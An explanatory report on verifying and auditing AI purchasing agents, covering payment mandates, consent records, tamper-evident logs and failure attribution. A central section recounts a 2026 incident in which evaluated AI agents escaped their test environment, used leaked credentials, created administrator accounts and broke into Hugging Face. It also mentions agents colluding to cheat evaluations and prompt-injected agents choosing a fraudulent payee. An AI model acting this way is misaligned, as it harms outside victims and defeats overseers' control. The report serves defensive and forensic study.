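AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement in which the company that provides the agent signs in place of Mara. The signature then proves only that this company vouches for her consent. AP2 requires the company to keep its signing key where the agent can't reach it, but a supplier can't check this from the mandate.

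Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a similar draft standard, describes a chain of three signed layers. A credential provider certifies the key on Mara's device for about a year, Mara signs her limits with that key, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key. The limits can last from 24 hours to 30 days, but the agent's signature lasts only about five minutes. If Mara approves the final purchase herself, her signature lasts about 15 minutes and the agent just forwards it.

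Visa does more of the checking inside its own network. Mara authenticates her instruction with a passkey, a login key tied to her device. The agent then asks Visa for card credentials for a specific amount and merchant. Visa compares this request with her instruction, and later compares the merchant's request for payment with the credentials it issued. The agent must be in Visa's registry so that Visa can check the agent's signature when it asks for the credentials (Visa's developer guide).

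Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on signed web requests, includes a field called "Agent Intent". Visa says this field indicates that a trusted agent is there to look up or buy a specific product. A merchant can use it to see what the agent is trying to do, which may differ from what Mara asked for.

An OAuth authorization server can also get Mara's approval through her phone and tie it to a grant. Kasselman and colleagues suggest CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), an OpenID standard, for this, but concede that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task.

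In Liu and colleagues' framework, the agent proposes limits as rules that a computer can apply, such as allowing an item only if it costs $50 or less. The server shows Mara its interpretation of the rules, then signs a record of her consent. The ordering system applies the rules to each request.

| Scheme | Signed or confirmed before the agent shops | Signed or confirmed at the purchase |
|---|---|---|
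| AP2, Mara absent | Mara's key signs the limits | The supplier signs the checkout; the agent's key signs the final mandates |
| AP2, Mara present | Nothing | The supplier signs the checkout; Mara's key signs the final mandates |
| Mastercard, Mara absent | Mara's key signs the limits | The agent's key signs one statement for the card network and one for the supplier |
| Visa | Mara confirms her card details and sets up a passkey | Mara confirms the instruction with her passkey; the agent signs its request for card credentials |
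| Liu and colleagues | The authorization server signs a record of Mara's approval | The ordering system applies the approved rules |

If Mara later denies approving a purchase, a signature from her own device is better evidence than a server's record, because relying on the record means trusting that the server showed her the right text and recorded her answer correctly.

### What the mandate proves about the €4,900 order

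Suppose Mara used AP2 and signed an open payment mandate whose only limit was a maximum of €5,000. The agent finds the look-alike shop, which signs a checkout for €4,900 worth of bolts. The agent signs the closed mandates. Mara's credential provider finds that the signatures are valid, the agent's key is the one she approved, and €4,900 is below the limit, so it releases the payment.

The documents prove that Mara's key approved a €5,000 limit, that the agent's key accepted this checkout and that the shop offered these goods at this price. In a dispute, Mara couldn't plausibly claim that she had set a €500 limit, and the shop couldn't claim that the agent had agreed to a higher price. Investigators could also use the payment receipt to trace the transaction.

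The documents don't show whether Mara would have accepted this shop or why the agent chose it. Prompt injection, a misreading and an unwanted goal would all produce the same signatures, so the mandate provides no evidence for one over another. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others, and who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

Tighter terms would help, but their value depends on who checks them:

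| Term that Mara adds | Who checks it | Effect on the look-alike order |
|---|---|---|
| The payee must be Birch | Her credential provider and sometimes the card network | Blocks the payment |
| 5,000 bolts with Birch's item number | The supplier | Little, since a dishonest shop can copy the number or skip the check |
| A maximum of €4,600 | Her credential provider and sometimes the card network | Blocks this order, but the fraudster can lower the price |
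| An expiry time one hour away | Everyone who receives the mandate | Blocks the order only if the agent finds the shop later |
| Mara must approve the final order | Mara | Blocks the order if she notices the wrong address |

Naming Birch as the payee is the most effective term because someone other than the fraudster checks it. AP2 also lets Mara list acceptable merchants in the checkout mandate, but the merchant checks that list, and here the merchant is the fraudster. Mara could still use the list later to prove that the shop accepted an order it should have refused.

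Checking the payee requires reliable identifiers. AP2 requires a name and ID for the merchant, but the merchant's web address is optional. Visa notes that someone has to link the merchant identifier an agent supplies to the one in the merchant's payment request. If two systems identify Birch differently, they may reject a genuine order or accept a false one.

The agent also drafts the mandate, so a hostile page could lead it to propose the look-alike as the payee. Mara would then have to spot the difference between `birch-bolts.example` and `shop.birch.example` on her phone. Alder could avoid this by taking payees from its own supplier directory instead of from the agent.

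Naming a single supplier prevents the agent from finding a better price elsewhere. As a compromise, Alder could let Mara approve a list of 20 suppliers it has already vetted. AP2 lets the agent reveal only the relevant entry, so Birch wouldn't learn which other suppliers are on the list.

The €5,000 limit also applies to each payment, not to the total, so a misled agent could spend €9,800 by using the same mandate for two orders of €4,900. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing a mandate unless the supplier or payment company has rejected the earlier order. Payment companies may refuse the second order, but AP2 doesn't require them to. For repeat purchases, Mara can set a total budget, which the payment side has to track.

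Software could also misread the amount. AP2 defines the maximum in cents, so Mara's €5,000 limit becomes 500000, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that followed the example would read her limit as €500,000.

### Vague instructions

Mara's instruction may contain terms that no payment company can check, such as "good quality" or "a reliable supplier". Mastercard says the decisive challenge is turning delegated intent into enforceable limits. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new kind of limit to define how to evaluate it, and if a recipient doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat that limit as failed. "Reliable" therefore has to be replaced with something a recipient can check, such as "on Alder's supplier list".

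Some details in the mandate are not enforced. Under Mastercard's draft, software checks the amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, color and size are only informational. If Mara asks for a particular brand of bolt and the agent buys another, the payment can still go through. The signed description would help her show later that the agent bought the wrong brand.

AP2 is meant to catch misreadings earlier. Before Mara leaves, the agent has to tell her what it thinks she wants, and she has to confirm it. A supplier that can't tell whether an order meets her terms can also refuse it and require her to come back and approve the final version. Both checks help with honest mistakes, but the look-alike shop has no reason to ask for her approval.

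Liu and colleagues would label each approval with the amount of interpretation behind it, such as "medium". If Mara typed "5,000 M8 bolts from Birch, at most €5,000", the system would have little to interpret. If she typed "sort out the bolts", it would have to fill in nearly all the details, and an auditor could review that order first. The label helps people find doubtful orders afterwards but doesn't block them.

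### Approving without reading

If mandates can't capture everything Mara wants, she can approve each final order herself. Many people may prefer this anyway, since Mastercard reports that only one in ten are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. However, her signature doesn't show whether she read the order carefully or approved it without looking.

A buyer's habits determine how strongly her approval indicates that an order is correct. Suppose a careful buyer approves 95% of correct orders and 5% of wrong ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of the order being correct. If a hurried buyer approves 99% of both, the ratio is 1, so her approval is no evidence that the order is correct, only that the prompt reached someone who could unlock the phone.

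The record that Liu and colleagues propose includes the text on the screen, so it would reveal a misleading prompt. If the screen showed "Birch, €4,900" and the money went to the look-alike, Mara approved a different purchase. If it showed the look-alike's address, she had a chance to notice, but the record can't establish that she noticed.

An approval also becomes weaker evidence with age. In one of the framework's examples, the token remains valid for about 13½ hours, so Mara could approve a purchase at breakfast and the agent could act on it that night, after the price or her needs had changed. Liu and colleagues recommend that each organization set a maximum age for approvals and ask again after that.

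But asking more often can make people read less. If Mara gets 40 routine prompts a day, she will probably stop reading them. Alder could let the agent buy from known suppliers within tight limits, and ask her only about new payees or unusual amounts. It could also occasionally send her a test order that she should refuse. If she approves most of these, Alder shouldn't rely on her to catch a look-alike shop.

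## How was the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion traced to OpenAI?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but didn't know who was running it. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave inside its own network but didn't know they had reached Hugging Face. The two companies found the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

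### From intrusion to announcement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The activity that Hugging Face later reconstructed begins at 02:28 UTC |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems; the last recovered action is at 14:14 UTC on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events and the model unknown |
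| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls in its own network |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's own forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions.

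When the intrusion began depends on which activity is counted as part of it. According to OpenAI's report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that agents had used two Hugging Face users' accounts weeks before the July breach. OpenAI's report records activity of this kind on 26 May, but attributes it to an unrelated research workload and finds no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion, so it may well be a separate event. Still, OpenAI's agents had used other people's accounts at Hugging Face more than six weeks before anyone publicly connected the company with an intrusion there.

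### What Hugging Face could work out alone

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company recognized from the intruder's behavior that it was an AI agent. The agent carried out thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments and appeared to be built on a framework for security research. This evidence did not identify who was operating it.

Hugging Face didn't know whether the model was a hosted one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open one without restrictions. It was neither. OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse such work for the test. Naming the model might not have helped much anyway, because many customers can use the same model once it is on sale. According to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, OpenAI released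 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models it named, that same month.

Hugging Face was also unusually lucky to recover some of the agents' own logs, which it found while stopping the intrusion, on an outside machine the agents had been using. It matched these logs with records from its own platform. Without those logs, it would have had to infer much of the intruder's activity from its own records.

### Innocent names in the records

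The identities attached to the activity mostly belonged to people who had nothing to do with it. The clearest example is an account at a service that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The account holder's credential had leaked onto the public internet, and the agents used the account to store files from 9 to 13 July. If an investigator had asked Organization 1 who held the account, it would have named another victim.

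The agents also directed the intrusion from a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using for something else. Forlini reports that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. At Hugging Face, the agents had the exposed credentials of 14 users. By 28 July, OpenAI had counted four outside accounts on four services that its models had used during the incident.

An investigator could have traced the network traffic to Modal, used Modal's records to identify its customer, and then used that customer's records, if they existed, to trace the activity one step further back. Each step would have required cooperation or a legal order.

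Hugging Face had one clue that pointed directly at OpenAI. On 20 July, it told OpenAI that the hostname of an internal OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. Hugging Face may not have found the hostname by 16 July, or may not have known what to make of it. OpenAI was a customer, so the hostname could have appeared in Hugging Face's systems for ordinary reasons, and an intruder could also have planted it to mislead investigators.

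### How the evidence came together

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls by internal roles connected with Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the agents. Staff traced the calls to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. They began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point they had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

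The investigation then led OpenAI to the Organization 1 account. OpenAI preserved the account's files, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August, and describes it as the moment OpenAI realized that the two incidents were the same.

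Three matches supported that conclusion:

| Match | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials in OpenAI's preserved files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI's agents and the intruder held the same secrets | Two thieves can copy the same credential if it is public |
| The Organization 1 account appeared in both investigations | They used the same storage | The login for this account had leaked, so others could have used it |
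| OpenAI's internal hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation | The intruder knew or used an OpenAI system | It could have been ordinary customer data or a false trail |

OpenAI's report says only that the credentials made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname and the shared account then strengthened the case. Each match has a different innocent explanation, and all of them would have to be true for the intruder to be someone else. OpenAI also had records of its agents' actions, which an outside investigator would not have had.

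Neither company could have made this comparison alone, because OpenAI didn't know which credentials Hugging Face had replaced and Hugging Face didn't know what was in OpenAI's files.

### What each standard would have changed

Workload identity would have helped most inside OpenAI. Until early July, many of its research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory. If every test run had held its own short-lived SPIFFE or WIMSE identity, staff could have traced a suspicious log entry to a particular run. OpenAI's report lists "insufficient attribution" of network activity among the risks that its controls were meant to address. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but that alone wouldn't give each run its own identity.

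Even separate identities would have become less reliable as the agents gained control. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, so some of the names in its logs belonged to accounts the company had never approved. Hugging Face would not have seen any of these identities, because the agents had no reason to present them there.

OAuth's delegation tokens would not have helped trace the intrusion. The agents used credentials that had leaked from Hugging Face's users, so their actions appeared to come from those users' accounts. Key-bound tokens could have blocked part of the intrusion and kept some innocent users out of the records, but they would not have added OpenAI's name.

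Signed web requests would probably not have identified the agents either. OpenAI didn't intend its test agents to visit outside websites, so it had no reason to give them a key for signing requests.

If OpenAI had instead signed all traffic at the edge of its network, including traffic it didn't expect, the requests that reached Hugging Face would still have lacked OpenAI's signature because they came from other people's machines. But the outside services that the agents contacted directly might have logged the signature, and an investigator who traced the requests back to those services could then have found OpenAI's address. This would have worked only if every route out of the network passed through the signing point, and the agents had found a route that OpenAI didn't know about.

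Company identifiers and mandates would have added little. The agents showed Hugging Face no OpenAI credential that could have contained a company identifier. A mandate could have recorded that Hugging Face was outside the test, but OpenAI already says its agents went beyond what it intended.

A shared warning might have saved a few days. Hugging Face couldn't warn the operator because it didn't know who the operator was, but OpenAI contacted it on 17 July for its own reasons. If Hugging Face had by then identified the Organization 1 account and given customers the account's name, OpenAI could have searched its own records for that name the same day. Breached companies are often reluctant to share such details widely, because doing so may expose other victims or show an intruder what investigators have found.

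### An alert at one company, no name at the other

OpenAI's alert shows the advantage of having the operator monitor its own identities. OpenAI knew what its internal roles normally did, so it could recognize unusual calls without knowing anything about Hugging Face. OpenAI staff found the link to the intrusion the day after the alert, while Hugging Face had been trying to identify the intruder for longer without success.

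However, the alert came almost six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face, too late to prevent anything there. It also came partly by chance, because the activity that triggered it was, according to OpenAI's report, not part of the chain of events that led to the intrusion. If the agents had stopped all activity on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July, and OpenAI might have learned of its role much later or not at all.

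Earlier alerts had not been enough for OpenAI to connect the intrusion to its own agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff linked this to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. So by 17 July, OpenAI had both evidence that its agents had broken rules during cybersecurity tests and a public report of an unidentified agent at Hugging Face, but it asked only whether its own data was safe.

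Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays Reuters' explanation that OpenAI usually tests several advanced models at once, and that the volume of data makes it hard to pick out one agent. Giving each test run its own identity would address this problem. OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate knowing what to look for.

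An identity that Hugging Face could read would have been more useful, because Hugging Face could have seen OpenAI's name on 11 July and called that day, while the intrusion was under way, instead of waiting nine days for OpenAI to call. But no current standard can make an agent present its operator's name when it is using somebody else's account. Better identification of workloads inside the operator is a less ambitious goal, but much more achievable.

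### Which software did it?

The link to OpenAI identified who operated the agents, but it is harder to say which agent acted. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 agents worked together on the attack. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents exchanged credentials on an improvised message board, so the agent that found a credential was not necessarily the one that used it. A list of which run sent each request may therefore not show which agent found the credential. To reconstruct what each agent contributed, an investigator needs the messages between agents as well as their requests to Hugging Face.

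Only OpenAI could give outsiders access to most of that material. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe working at OpenAI for six days in total. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May activity and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI could remove information from what they published, but they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is a useful check on how the agents behaved, but it didn't independently test how the companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI.

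### A cooperative operator

OpenAI helped prove its own involvement by preserving the agents' files, contacting Hugging Face about the credentials and announcing its role the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent". A criminal operator would have had strong reasons to delete the files and stay silent. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and investigators with legal powers might have traced it to OpenAI through Modal or Organization 1 without OpenAI's help, but probably not in four days.

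In September, outside researchers also found material that the agents had left on public websites, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. They linked it to the intrusion partly because it mentioned OpenAI's internal Artifactory server. Hugging Face had not known about this collection but confirmed that the material matched its own evidence. An outsider could therefore sometimes find an operator's traces without the operator's help. However, the researchers already knew who was responsible and roughly when the intrusion took place, which made the search far easier than it would have been on 16 July.

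Incidents involving Anthropic, another AI developer, suggest that victims may often have even less evidence for tracing an intrusion. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found that its models had compromised systems at three organizations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and dates the earliest incidents to April. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed.

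In both cases, the decisive records belonged to the operator, and the case became public because the operator examined its records and disclosed what it found. Cases in which an operator kept quiet about its findings, or never looked, would be missing from this comparison. The two disclosures therefore can't show how often victims identify the operator of an agent, and they probably make attribution look easier than it is.

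## What records does an investigator need?

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies identified the operator by comparing records that neither could see alone. A dispute between Alder and Birch could need a similar comparison. Suppose an order for 50,000 bolts reaches Birch's ordering API, and Mara says she asked for 5,000. An investigator might begin with these questions:

| Question | Record that would help | Who holds it |
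|---|---|---|
| What did the order contain when it arrived? | The request, its headers and its time of arrival | Birch |
| Which credential came with it? | The token's ID or the signature, and the result of each check | Birch |
| Who obtained that credential, and how? | The log of issued credentials | The token issuer |
| Had anyone withdrawn it? | The log of cancellations | The token issuer |
| What did Mara ask for? | Her instruction | Alder |
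| What did the agent read before it ordered? | Saved web pages and tool results | Alder |
| What did the model return, and which version was it? | The log of model calls | The model provider, and Alder if it keeps a copy |
| Which machine was running the agent? | Records of rented machines and their connections | The cloud host |

No single party can settle some of the most important questions. To find out where the extra zero came from, the investigator has to compare the quantity in Mara's instruction, the model's output, the request Alder sent and the order Birch received. If 50,000 first appears in the model's output, the cause is probably something the model read or misread. If Alder's outgoing request still contains 5,000, something changed the number on the way to Birch. Alder may hold most of these records, but it has a stake in the outcome, so copies from the model provider and Birch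 are useful even when Alder's log looks complete.

Identifying the fourteenth copy also requires records from several parties. Alder has to match the token ID in Birch's log to a copy, and the cloud host can then confirm that the copy's machine was running and connected to Birch. If any of them has deleted its records, the investigator may be left with several possible copies.

### The minimum audit record

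An audit record is a stored entry that shows which identity did what, when and under which authority. In their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool it wants to use
- the action it requests, and whether the system allows it
- the time, and an identifier for the transaction or request
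- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access or other remedy, and the reason for it

With these fields, Birch could show that it allowed `spiffe://alder.example/purchasing` to place an order for Mara at 09:00:10. It might not be able to show the quantity, because the draft doesn't specify how much detail the "action" field needs.

The list also omits the model version, the prompt, the content the agent retrieved and the output of its tools. Without these records, an investigator can establish that the agent had permission to order bolts but not why it ordered ten times too many. Kasselman and colleagues separately require enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behavior afterwards, but they leave each company to work out how much monitoring is enough.

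*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps an investigator. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including everything each agent received and produced. An AI investigator that could search the full record found the step that caused the failure in 30% of runs. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found the step in 17%. The researchers also examined an older collection of 184 failures whose logs contain only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

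Permissions can change while an agent works, as when a company lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation. An audit entry that contains only the limit at the start of the task would miss the change. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF draft, therefore proposes that audits record how authorization changes over time and link the changes across companies.

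Companies also lack a common format for the fuller record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one that includes session details and the messages exchanged. According to slides presenting the proposal at an IETF meeting, the record also includes tool calls and the model's written reasoning, and no IETF standard yet covers such records across vendors.

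### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Alder could edit an ordinary log after the dispute begins. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident, which means that a later change leaves a detectable sign. One way to achieve this is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. Alder's log of the bolt order might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

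| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02, Mara asks for 5,000 bolts | none | `a41f` |
| 2 | 09:00:09, the model returns an order for 50,000 | `a41f` | `7c03` |
| 3 | 09:00:10, the agent sends the order to Birch | `7c03` | `e958` |

Suppose Alder later changes entry 2 to 5,000. The entry's hash changes to, say, `19bd`, which no longer matches the previous hash recorded in entry 3. Alder can hide the change by recalculating entry 3 as well, but this gives the log a new final hash. Anyone who saved `e958` can tell that someone has altered the log. If nobody outside Alder saved it, Alder can quickly rewrite the whole chain, or delete the last few entries without leaving a gap.

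Checking one entry in a long chain is slow. To connect the first of a million entries to the final hash, an auditor has to work through all the later ones. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The log's software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until a single hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the calculation is:

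root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, Alder gives the auditor the entry, *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the root. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries need about 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 640 bytes. It doesn't reveal the text of Alder's other orders to the auditor.

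Neither structure can detect an event that Alder never recorded. If the agent places an order through a program that doesn't write to the log, the chain has no missing number and every hash matches. Nor can either structure detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the software writes "5,000" while sending 50,000, the hashes can show only whether the entry was changed later.

In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman proposes a signed, hash-chained receipt for each action, but forbids companies to present one as evidence that the recorded inputs are true or complete, or that the agent did nothing outside the monitored system. The slides for *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, by contrast, claim to offer cryptographic proof that the record matches the agent's behavior, which a signature can't provide. Evidence about the machine and its software can make an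 accurate record more likely, but it can't rule out an action that the logging software didn't capture.

Companies can reduce this risk by not letting the agent write its own log. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their language models. It recorded every request and response, and the tool interactions that followed, without changes to the agents. A record made this way would be harder for a misled agent to falsify. Alder still controls the program, though, so an investigator needs Birch's log to find an order that Alder left out.

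### Outside witnesses

Because Alder can rebuild its own log, someone else has to hold evidence of what the log contained at the time. The simplest choice is Birch. Alder could sign the latest hash of its log and send it with every order. If Alder later produced a different history, Birch could show that it didn't match the hashes it had received. This takes almost no extra work and may be enough for two regular trading partners.

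It works less well when more companies are involved, because Alder could keep two logs and show one to Birch and the other to an auditor. Each log would pass every check on its own. Cryptographers call this equivocation, and detecting it requires the recipients to compare their logs or rely on a common witness.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe such a witness, which they call a transparency service. Their architecture is known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), and the IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. With this system, the bolt order could go through four steps:

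1. Alder signs a statement about the order and sends it to the service. It can encrypt the contents.
2. The service checks the statement against its admission rules and adds it to a log that permits additions but no changes.
3. The service returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. The proof can come from a Merkle tree.
4. Birch, or an auditor, checks the receipt with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

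The service could also show different parties conflicting versions of its log, but it would have to sign contradictory proofs, and an auditor who obtained both could expose it. A similar system, Certificate Transparency, already logs website certificates so that domain owners can look for ones they never requested.

Alder can still register a false statement. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but holds them accountable. After registering an entry for 5,000 bolts, Alder can't quietly replace it with one for 50,000 when Birch produces the order. But Alder can rewrite anything it hasn't yet registered, so if it registers its log once a day, it has up to a day to change an entry.

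The published architecture covers statements about software products, such as lists of components and test results. Using it for agents' actions depends on less mature proposals. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) makes the agent's operator the issuer and has an independent "evidence custodian" run the log. The custodian would check the hash chain, the order of events and the sequence numbers before accepting a record. These checks would reveal a missing sequence number, but not an action that was never given a number. Emirdag's and Toraman's drafts are individual proposals, and each author works for a company in this area. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the web interface, was also still a draft in May 2026.

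### Matching records from different companies

Investigators may have to combine these logs months later, and inaccurate clocks are a common problem. Suppose Alder lowers the agent's spending limit at 09:00:05, and an order reaches Birch at 09:00:13. If Birch's clock is ten seconds slow, its log will show the order arriving at 09:00:03, before the lower limit applied. Both companies should set their clocks from a reliable source and log any clock error they find.

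An investigator can sometimes work out the order of events from the records without relying on clocks. If Birch's reply contains a random number and Alder's next entry includes that number, Alder must have written the entry after Birch sent the reply.

The companies also need a shared identifier for each order. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time and content. If Birch receives 20 orders a second and the clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, 1,200 orders could match a single entry at Alder by time alone. An identifier that Alder sends and Birch logs reduces the possible matches to one, provided Alder never reuses it. Birch can guard against reuse by adding its own number and returning it to Alder. The transaction identifier in Kasselman and colleagues' list could serve as the shared identifier only if both companies log the same value.

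Birkholz and colleagues note that a signature may fail to verify after it expires even though the signed item is still valid. Birch should therefore save the certificate and the issuer's key as they stood on the day of the order, along with Alder's public key. Independent evidence of the date also helps. A thief who steals Alder's key in March can sign a false order dated January, but can't obtain a receipt that a transparency service issued in January.

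Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an access token's ID or hash instead of the token itself, which a thief could copy from the log. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a token produced later is the one Birch accepted, but not to read the names inside it. Birch should therefore log the important claims separately or make sure the issuer keeps them.

A copy of an agent may exist for only a few minutes, and any log it writes to its own temporary disk disappears when it stops. It therefore needs to send each log entry to separate storage as it works, along with its own ID, its credential's ID and its software version. The cloud host's record of which customer rented the machine should also outlast the machine.

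### How much to keep, and for how long

The order becomes harder to explain once one company deletes its part of the evidence. Suppose the model provider deletes prompts after 30 days, and Birch raises the dispute when its invoice is 60 days old. Unless Alder kept a copy, nobody can show what the model received. Kasselman and colleagues leave the retention period to each deployment's security policy, so companies that trade through agents should agree on one in their contract. They should also agree to preserve relevant records as soon as either reports a problem.

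Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't explicitly require hash chains or outside witnesses.

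These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that buys bolts probably falls into neither group. Even if it fell into one, six months might be too short for a dispute over payment.

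Storage cost is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. Suppose each task involves 30 model calls and each call takes up 80 kilobytes. At 100,000 tasks a month, Alder would add 240 gigabytes of records a month. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one month's records would cost less than $5 a month. Protecting and searching them costs more, because prompts may contain customers' names, trade secrets or passwords typed by mistake, and a thief who reached the archive would get all of this at once.

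One compromise is to put only hashes in the shared log and keep the originals under stricter control. Toraman forbids raw prompts and tool inputs in receipts for this reason. If Mara's instruction later matters, Alder can produce it, and the investigator can compare its hash with the one in the log. But if Alder has deleted the original, the hash can't be used to recover it. Plain hashes also give short values little protection. A computer can hash every quantity from 1 to 1,000,000 in a few seconds and find the match, so Toraman allows a keyed hash for guessable values.

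Companies could also remove only the sensitive parts. Slides from another IETF meeting propose deleting a single entry from the model's reasoning if it contains personal data, and keeping the rest of the record. This protects the person but may remove the sentence that explains the order. It would make sense for Alder to keep the minimum audit fields for years and full prompts for a few months, with longer periods for large or unusual orders.

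### Can software find the agent that failed?

Someone still has to read even a complete record. An order may pass through a planning agent, a search agent and an ordering agent, and the log may have hundreds of entries. Researchers have been testing whether language models can identify which agent and which step caused a failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents, and Chen and colleagues drew their 21% estimate from it. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Automated methods identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the right step in at most 14.2%.

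Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step where it went wrong, partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the test's longer runs involve 5.7 agents on average. On those runs, the model GPT-4o named the right agent about 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time, so its reason for blaming the right agent was often wrong.

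Results have improved considerably since then. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map how each step depends on earlier ones, then estimates whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate program on a model's internal activity as the model reads the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks current models for the answer. All three used Who&When, whose short runs average about nine steps and long runs several times as many.

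| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency map, Wang and colleagues (best model for each) | 53% | 24% |
| Trained program, Jin and colleagues | 45% | 33% |
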